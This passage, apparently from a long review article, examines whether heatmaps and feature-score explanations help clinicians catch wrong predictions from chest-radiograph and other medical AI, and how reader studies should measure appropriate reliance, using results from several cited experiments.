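| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The margin beat enrichment in all six rows, and enrichment was close to chance in every row except DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The confidence-based detector combined the margin with how closely the model's scores for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied both versions unchanged to everyone else, as a manufacturer would if it calibrated a warning system before selling it. The confidence intervals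 rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment for either model at any site, which means it would put at most about one more pair in every 100 in the right order.

The other two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, did little better. The researchers ran them on at most 500 radiographs per site because both are slow to compute. For the transformer, the AUC for LIME and SHAP enrichment stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. These results matter because Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this kind of transformer, so its failure alone could have been due to the method.

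In Hanoi, 656 of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong, a false-flag rate of 0.566. Keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins lowers the rate to 0.421, whereas keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowers it only to 0.503. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raises the rate from 0.636 to 0.648.

Confidence was the better signal but still a weak one. If the hospital in Hanoi had kept only the 580 flags with the largest margins, about 244 of them would have been wrong, and it would have discarded about 168 of the 504 correct flags. Few hospitals would accept losing a third of their true findings, so the margin is better suited to choosing which flags need a closer look than to deleting flags.

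### A relationship that reversed between hospitals

Adding enrichment made the detector worse for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, even though enrichment was informative there on its own. The detector had been calibrated at NIH, where, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong. It therefore learned to treat high enrichment as a sign that a flag was wrong. In Hanoi, high enrichment went with correct flags, so the detector adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction.

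Chapagai and colleagues then refitted the detector on the Hanoi data. The weight on enrichment changed from −0.071 to +0.348, but the gain in AUC was only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024). Even with the correct sign, enrichment did not measurably improve the detection of wrong flags.

The researchers think that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose, for example, that heatmaps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.9 and heatmaps for infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung) always have 1.4, whether or not the flag is correct. Two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind. At the first, 30 of the heart flags and 70 of the infiltrate flags are correct. At the second, 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltrate flags are correct. The AUC for enrichment would be 0.30 at the first hospital and 0.70 at the second, even though enrichment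 can't distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones within either finding.

The study's results for single findings fit this account. Chapagai and colleagues looked at every combination of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. For DenseNet-121, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations, while the margin beat chance in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 combinations, while the margin did so in 18. The median AUC for DenseNet-121's enrichment within a finding was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so most of the apparent improvement in Hanoi disappeared when the researchers compared flags for one disease at a time. A doctor judging a pneumothorax flag is also considering a single disease, since they already know which finding the software has flagged.

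Differences in labelling may also have contributed. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on the labels, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. Some NIH flags counted as wrong probably marked real findings that were missing from the labels, so their heatmaps would look like those of correct flags.

### Why the heatmap repeats the score

In many convolutional networks, including DenseNet-121, the link between the heatmap and the score is exact. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps of H by W cells (1,024 maps of 10 by 10 cells in this study). Let Aₖ(u,v) be the value of map k at cell (u,v). The network averages each map over all its cells, a step called global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a weight wₖ for the finding and adds a constant b, which gives the score before the sigmoid function:

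z = b + Σₖ wₖ × [(1/HW) × Σ Aₖ(u,v)], where the inner sum runs over all cells.

The class activation map uses the same weights but applies them in each cell, before any averaging:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(u,v).

Averaging M over the grid involves the same additions and multiplications as the formula for z, in a different order. The result is therefore

(1/HW) × Σ M(u,v) = z − b.

The score z is the map's average plus a constant b, which is the same for every patient. Suppose a tiny network's map has four cells with values 6, 2, 1 and −1, and b is −0.5. The average is 2, so z is 1.5, which the sigmoid function converts into the emergency patient's 0.82.

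Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map. Its weight for each feature map is wₖ/HW by the first formula, and it sets negative totals to zero, so its map for the tiny network would be 6, 2, 1 and 0, each divided by HW. Chapagai and colleagues checked the match on eight radiographs and found that the two calculations differed by at most about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

A doctor who sees a score of 0.82 and then takes a bright heatmap as confirmation is therefore counting the same evidence twice. The heatmap does show where that evidence is, however. If the 6 in the example moved from the lung to a marker in the corner of the film, the score would stay the same and the enrichment would fall. So the derivation doesn't prove that enrichment can't reveal wrong predictions. Among flags, enrichment and the margin were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. Enrichment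 added new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was correct. A confident false flag comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

The derivation doesn't apply to the transformer, which has no pooling step of this kind. The transformer's explanations were no better for detecting wrong flags, so the study's main result doesn't depend on the formula.

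### Missed findings and an old threshold

Enrichment was more informative when the software did not flag a radiograph. DenseNet-121's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for healthy radiographs, giving AUCs of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Reversing the direction of the test makes an AUC of 0.221 equivalent to 0.779. In the missed cases, the model had detected some evidence of disease, but not enough to reach the threshold. The margin already captures most of this information, with AUCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842 at the three sites.

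When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector at each new site, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings. At Stanford, the AUC rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, it rose by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. This is the study's best evidence in favour of explanations. To benefit, a hospital would need its own labelled cases and software that computes a heatmap even when it raises no flag. The gain came from a statistical model that received enrichment as a number, so a doctor looking at the heatmap might not see the same signal.

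The thresholds caused a much larger problem with missed findings. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (about one of 121 cases). The transformer detected none. DenseNet-121 still distinguished patients with edema from those without (AUC 0.83), but nearly all the scores for patients with edema fell below the threshold set at NIH. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart also dropped, from 40.9% to 13.6%, while the transformer's sensitivity rose for some other findings.

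If the software draws a heatmap only when it raises a flag, doctors at Stanford would have seen no heatmap for the other 120 patients with edema. Counting missed cases in a labelled local sample is enough to discover the fault without an explanation, and using local cases to set a new threshold would address it directly.

### How far the result extends

The study is a preprint and tested two models that the researchers trained themselves, not commercial products. It included only 16 radiographs with a pneumothorax from Stanford and 18 from Hanoi, so it provides little direct evidence about software like the emergency department's at a new hospital. The researchers added the refitted detectors and the analyses of single findings after their planned analysis, so those results are more tentative than the 0.011 limit.

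A more serious limit is that enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. The chest region includes both lungs and the heart, so a heatmap on the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one on the correct lung. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, which left few obviously misplaced heatmaps to detect. A radiologist might notice that a heatmap for pneumothorax highlights the heart, but enrichment can't capture that. Other statistics might do better. Chapagai and colleagues suggest disagreement between explanation methods, which was large in their data, but they did not test it as a warning signal. They also ran no reader study, so their results don't show how radiologists would have judged the same heatmaps.

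The study counts strongly against a common argument for heatmaps, that a doctor will spot an error because the heatmap highlights the wrong part of the image. When DenseNet-121 was wrong, its heatmap usually highlighted the chest.

### Where explanations have helped

Some studies outside medicine have found that explanations help detect wrong predictions. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, ranked concepts that people can name by how strongly an image activated them, and used that ranking instead of a single confidence score for each category. The method reduced the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 9% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. A doctor might similarly distrust a pneumothorax flag if the model's activation for "visible lung edge" were low. But the method needs a model that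 can score such concepts reliably, and good results on satellite images don't establish that one exists for radiographs.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used the size of an explanation to detect wrong predictions. A formal explanation is a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the model's answer as long as the other pixels change only within stated limits. On 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions for handwritten digits, and the same numbers for traffic signs, explanation size was competitive with the model's confidence at detecting errors. These are small images with clear answers, so the result does not show that explanation size would help much in a hospital where the model's confidence is already available.

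*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested, on everyday photographs, which signals help detect a model's errors beyond its own confidence. Measures of how well a network separates its categories were redundant with confidence. Signals based on how typical an image is of the training examples in its predicted category did help, though less when confidence was already good at detecting errors. This suggests that a hospital might detect more errors by comparing a radiograph with past cases than by looking at a picture of the evidence behind the score, although the comparison wouldn't explain the output.

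People may also see things in a heatmap that a single number doesn't capture. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) includes an experiment in which participants tried to predict a model's answers. Heatmaps helped them predict the model's wrong answers but made them worse at predicting its correct ones.

The case for using explanations to detect changes in a whole population is stronger. *Explanation Shift* (2023) uses the fact that SHAP's base value and feature scores add up to the model's output, so two patients with different outputs must differ in at least one feature score. Patients with different feature scores can still have the same output, so explanations can reveal changes that don't show up in the outputs.

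*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs. In the training data, the first input ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution in both cases, running from 1 to 3, so a check on the outputs alone would miss the change. The feature scores would change clearly, from an average of 0 for both inputs in the training data to +1 for the first and −1 for the second in the new data.

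In the same example, the alarm is raised even though the model is as accurate as before, because the true answer in the new data is still the sum of the two inputs, apart from random noise. An explanation shift is therefore a reason to check a model's accuracy, but doesn't by itself show that accuracy has fallen. Chapagai and colleagues found the same with real radiographs. DenseNet-121's enrichment for pneumothorax flags fell by 0.193 at Stanford and 0.253 in Hanoi, but the direction of such shifts varied with the finding and the model, and the shifts didn't indicate whether decisions had become less reliable. Combining all the findings hid the shift for DenseNet-121, because each hospital had a different mix of flags. A monitoring system would therefore have to track each finding separately, and it still couldn't identify the patients whose flags were wrong.

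Explanations might also help software decide when to defer, which means withholding its advice on a doubtful case and leaving the case to the clinician. Chapagai and colleagues cite one study that used explanation quality together with confidence to make this decision, and it reported only marginal gains within a single dataset. Even better detection of wrong predictions might not be enough. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

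## Measuring how clinicians rely on the system

A signal that separates right flags from wrong ones helps patients only if clinicians act on it, and a reader study can show whether they do. Many evaluations of medical explanations do not test this. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail. They excluded 84 that contained no evaluation with users and another 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task.

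Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the heatmap helps its own emergency doctors catch the pneumothorax software's mistakes.

### Comparing the right groups

The study has to compare doctors who see both the flag and the heatmap with doctors who see only the flag, because a comparison with unaided doctors would not separate the heatmap's effect from the flag's.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) used a suitable design, in which 85 clinical participants judged chest radiographs under four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Each participant judged 20 cases in every condition, so differences in skill between participants could not be mistaken for effects of the explanations. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions. They also repeatedly told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that a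 bad experience with one type of explanation would not affect how they treated the next.

### Asking for a judgement first

Each doctor should record a diagnosis before seeing the advice and then confirm or change it. Without that first diagnosis, a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the advice or was wrong from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider the difference between these two cases a major ethical one and base their measures of reliance on the first judgement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. However, 20 of the 22 also recruited novices, so most of this research provides little evidence about clinicians.

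Asking clinicians for a first judgement can itself change how they use the AI's advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on radiographs of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other group recorded provisional findings first and rarely revised them after seeing the AI's. This second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rated its advice as less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that agreed with it more gained only slightly in accuracy because they also accepted more of its errors.

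If the hospital's software displays the flag as soon as the radiograph opens, a two-step study, in which doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the flag, may underestimate over-reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on simultaneous display partly because many real decisions include no independent human judgement beforehand. The hospital could use the two-step procedure with most doctors and show the flag immediately to a smaller group. If the smaller group accepts wrong flags much more often, the two-step results underestimate over-reliance.

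### Including enough wrong advice

If the test set contains few model errors, the hospital can't distinguish careful doctors from those who accept every flag. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem in a study where participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. Each participant saw eight reviews that the model had classified correctly and eight that it had classified wrongly. The hospital's test set should likewise contain many wrong outputs, including false flags and missed collapses.

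The disadvantage is that doctors may notice how often the advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on highly reliable automation and under-relied on less reliable automation. Doctors who receive wrong advice in half the cases may become warier than they are at work, and the study would then overstate how well they resist errors. Overall accuracy on such a set of cases also doesn't predict accuracy in the department. To estimate that, the hospital has to measure doctors' responses to right and wrong advice separately, then weight the results by how often each kind of advice occurs in practice.

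### Adding a placebo explanation

Drug trials compare a treatment with a placebo because patients can feel better after taking an inert pill. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) applies the same reasoning to software. It cites research in which social media users were more satisfied with their news feed when they had settings to prioritise items, even though the settings did nothing.

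For the pneumothorax software, the placebo could be the heatmap of another flagged patient. Doctors would see an equally colourful picture that contains no information about their own patient. If they do as well with the placebo as with the real heatmap, and better than doctors with no heatmap, the benefit comes from having a picture to look at, perhaps because it makes them look longer. Without a placebo group, the hospital would wrongly attribute that benefit to the heatmap's content. The researchers would need to check each placebo, because another patient's heatmap could mark the right place by chance or fall so far outside the chest that doctors ignore it.

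*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants classified how large a model's error was with no written explanation, the real explanation, or a placebo explanation written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. Average confidence, in the same order, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. The real explanations raised confidence significantly, the placebo's effect fell just short of significance, and the two did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that the explanations' content caused the higher confidence.

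A placebo explanation can also do harm. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), the control group trained with saliency maps that carried no information about the classifier. In one task, this group became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who had seen no explanation.

### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two rates, which use only the cases where either the clinician's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both:

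relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, AI right, clinician switched to the AI's answer) / (first answer wrong, AI right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, AI wrong, clinician kept the first answer) / (first answer right, AI wrong)

Each term in brackets is a number of decisions. Both rates run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A clinician who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and one who never follows it has the reverse. A clinician who switches to the AI's answer in a random 60% of disagreements would average 0.60 and 0.40. The rates therefore add up to more than 1 only if the clinician follows the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

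### A study of citations in dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these rates to study CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions.

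The table divides those decisions into the eight possible combinations. The first four counts come directly from the study's figures for the two rates, and the rest follow by subtraction from its totals.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
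| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

Relative AI reliance is 110/171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance is 31/48, or 64.6%. They add up to about 1.29, so the physicians distinguished right from wrong advice better than chance. They still rejected 61 correct answers from CORA and gave up 17 correct answers of their own after CORA gave wrong ones. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

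These results don't show how much the citations helped. Every physician saw them, so the 11.8-point gain could have come entirely from CORA's answers. No group reconsidered the question without advice, so some of the gain could also have come from thinking about it a second time. The physicians also had to rate every citation before continuing, and busy clinicians may not read sources as carefully.

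Chanda and colleagues then split the two rates by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support for CORA's answer were more likely to correct their own mistakes, but also to abandon a correct answer. When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, they gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

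This is an association, because the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer and before making their final choice. A physician already inclined to accept the answer may have been more willing to see the passage as supportive. Physicians may also have been less sure of themselves on difficult questions, and so more likely both to see support in a citation and to change their answer. In either case, the physician might have abandoned the correct answer even without the citation. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage.

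The most worrying result also depends on only 23 decisions. Physicians kept their answers in 8 of them, or 35% (95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%). If four more physicians had kept their answers, the rate would have been 52%. Even so, the gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to dismiss as chance.

Following a supportive citation was usually sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters judged at least one citation supportive, compared with 65.8% of the others. When physicians saw no supportive citation, they kept 23 correct answers that CORA contradicted, but also 33 wrong answers that it could have corrected. A warning to be more sceptical of citations might therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

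### How an average can hide harm

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, clinicians are right in 80% before they see its advice, and their errors are independent. Clinicians would be wrong and the AI right in 0.20 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 180 cases. Clinicians would be right and the AI wrong in 0.80 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 80 cases. Suppose also that an explanation raises the adoption of right advice from 60% to 65% and lowers resistance to wrong advice from 65% to 55%. The table shows the effect, assuming clinicians don't change their answer when the AI agrees with them.

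| First judgement and advice | Cases | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 180 | 108 | 117 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 80 | 52 | 44 |
| Both right | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 881 |

With the explanation, doctors correct nine more wrong diagnoses but also change eight more correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Accuracy rises only from 88.0% to 88.1%, so reporting accuracy alone would make the explanation appear to have almost no effect. Whether the exchange is acceptable depends on what the errors are. For example, nine fewer needless repeat scans would not make up for eight more untreated lung collapses.

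A more accurate AI makes such harm harder to see. In this example, average accuracy stays the same if resistance to wrong advice falls by 2.25 points for every point gained in adoption. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, the corresponding figures would be 190 and 40 cases, and resistance could fall by 4.75 points for every point gained in adoption without lowering average accuracy.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can reach the same accuracy while relying on an AI in very different ways. In their example, an AI gives 70 right and 30 wrong recommendations. One group rejects all 30 wrong recommendations but also 40 right ones. Another accepts all 30 wrong recommendations and rejects 10 right ones. Both groups are right in 60 cases, but only the first catches any of the AI's errors.

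*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment. People who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. Explanations can also improve reliance overall without helping people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without.

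### How many decisions a study needs

The number of independent decisions needed to estimate a rate p within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

For a relative self-reliance of 65% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.01, or about 87 decisions. In all 87, the clinician's initial decision must be right and the AI's advice wrong. With the accuracies in the earlier example, only 8% of ordinary cases meet that condition, so the study would need about 1,090 decisions in total. If half the advice were wrong, 40% of cases would meet it, and about 220 decisions would be enough. The dermatology study had 48 decisions that met the condition, which is why its estimate of 64.6% has a wide confidence interval, from 51.0% to 78.4%.

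Decisions by the same clinician aren't independent, because some people defer more than others. A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant decisions per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, so the study needs about 148 relevant decisions, or 19 clinicians. Decisions about the same case are related too. If 40 doctors judge the same five false flags, the hospital has 200 decisions about only five errors.

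Comparing two groups takes many more decisions than estimating one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 65% to 55%, the hospital would need about 370 independent, relevant decisions in each group. A small study can easily miss such a fall. Schemmer and colleagues found no significant change in relative self-reliance when they added explanations (71.9% without and 69.5% with), and took this as a sign that participants weren't simply following the AI more often. But their result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so it doesn't rule out the loss of resistance that spoiled eight cases in the example.

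### What trust questionnaires measure

In many studies, researchers also ask participants how much they trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. Other questionnaires have separate questions about qualities such as the system's ability, integrity and transparency.

Asking people about each case can show whether they trusted right advice more than wrong advice, which a single score for the whole system can't. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 lay people each judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. They rated their trust in each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, but they had difficulty distinguishing the three. Their ratings also didn't get closer to the AI's actual performance as they saw more cases.

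Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more reliance on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system, while those who used the explanations tended to report more. A hospital that chose the display with the highest reliance score might therefore favour one whose users check the evidence less.

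A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result, while average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Participants with higher trust also had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so a higher trust score could mean that doctors correct more of their own errors, accept more of the software's errors, or both. The hospital could still give doctors a questionnaire after the last case, because low trust might explain why they ignored a heatmap that could have helped them.

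## What clinicians did when shown heatmaps and feature scores

Several research teams have tested whether clinicians make better use of a model's advice when it comes with an explanation. Most of the models are several years old, and some teams wrote the advice themselves instead of running a model. A model's age matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because in many of these experiments the researchers chose which advice would be wrong and recorded what clinicians did with it.

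### Heatmaps that marked the bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice an error when the heatmap marks something irrelevant. The experiment included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and ran from April 2022 to January 2023. Participants reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

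Each participant was due to assess two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, the researchers had deliberately biased them. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This error should have been much easier to spot than the wrong flags that Chapagai and colleagues studied, whose heatmaps were mostly concentrated on the lungs and heart.

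Participants were 73.0% accurate without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The often-quoted gain of 4.4 points is relative to using no AI. Predictions alone produced 2.9 of those points, and the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap heavily.

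Jabbour and colleagues estimate that heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement. But participants who saw the heatmaps were still less accurate than they had been unaided, by 4.9 points even at the favourable end of their interval.

The participants were general hospital clinicians, and a radiologist might have been quicker to distrust a heatmap that highlighted the bones. Each participant also saw only three patients with biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn the model's pattern of errors. The models are at least four years old. Newer ones might make this kind of error less often, but that wouldn't help clinicians notice it.

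### Reasons for the wrong antidepressant

Feature scores did no better in an experiment on prescribing. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They ran the experiment in August 2019 and wrote the recommendations themselves, so they did not test an actual model.

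Each clinician answered 17 questions, five without advice and 12 with a recommended drug. The recommendation was right in eight cases and wrong in four. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored each option for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose.

The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
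- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules from two experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table gives their average scores with advice.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
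|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The score for wrong advice with features (0.262) was significantly below the baseline (0.357), but not significantly below the score for wrong advice without an explanation (0.298). The experiment therefore doesn't show that the features made wrong advice more harmful. It gives good evidence that wrong advice lowered scores, but no evidence that any explanation prevented this. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

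The clinicians' opinions of the advice did not reliably indicate how they used it. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more useful. They also tended to be more confident and to score lower.

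### What intensive-care doctors prescribed and where they looked

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how far AI advice changed prescriptions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers can usually tell whether advice about a diagnosis was right, but doctors disagree about the best dose of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis, so the study did not judge whether the advice improved prescriptions.

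In one study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed both treatments for 16 patients. Each doctor received no advice for some patients, the doses other doctors had chosen for some, an AI's suggested dose for others, and the AI's dose with simple feature scores for the rest. The AI system, AI Clinician, was trained on data from 17,083 patients in a database of hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012.

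The AI's recommendation alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from the doses doctors chose without advice, compared with 85 when feature scores were added. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without the scores. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have had as much influence as it could. Some doctors commented that the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

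The experiment can't show whether feature scores made doctors follow sensible dose suggestions more closely and reject poor ones more often, because nobody had labelled the suggestions as good or bad.

Doctors also rated how useful they found the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among consultants. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's prescriptions followed the explained suggestions.

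The same team then ran an eye-tracking study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw a recommendation on a screen with four explanations beside it, and could change their doses. The explanations showed similar patients from the training data, the estimated value of different doses, predicted mortality and feature scores. As in the antidepressant experiment, the researchers had invented the recommendations, this time making some of them deliberately unsafe.

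In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Explanations averaged 94 fixations each in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study had too few participants to confirm or rule out a difference.

The study could not separate the effects of the four explanations, and the number of times physicians looked at a display doesn't show what they took from it. A physician might understand a mortality figure at a glance and spend much longer on a list of features. The result therefore doesn't prove that physicians ignore explanations when advice is dangerous, although it is sometimes read that way. The study does add to the doubts about questionnaires, because physicians' ratings of each explanation did not correlate with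 how often they looked at it.

### Better results for explained advice

The most encouraging result for heatmaps comes from a task similar to the emergency department's. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion. The group advised by an AI without explanations had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and the group advised by an explainable AI had 83.8%, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

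Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images a reader catches and the share of healthy images the reader clears. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the share of diseased images they caught, they must have cleared about 67.8% of healthy images without explanations and 77.2% with them. In that case, the explanations helped radiologists avoid false alarms without missing more disease, which is what the emergency department wants from its heatmap.

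A sleep study also favoured transparency, although it tested more than feature scores. Sleep specialists mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, on overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight practitioners each scored about twelve hours of recordings. They worked without AI help, with a "black box" that only marked likely arousals, or with a "white box" that also gave explanations for them. The AI help was available either from the start or afterwards, as a quality check on their own scoring. The model was a modified version of DeepSleep, which won a competition in 2018.

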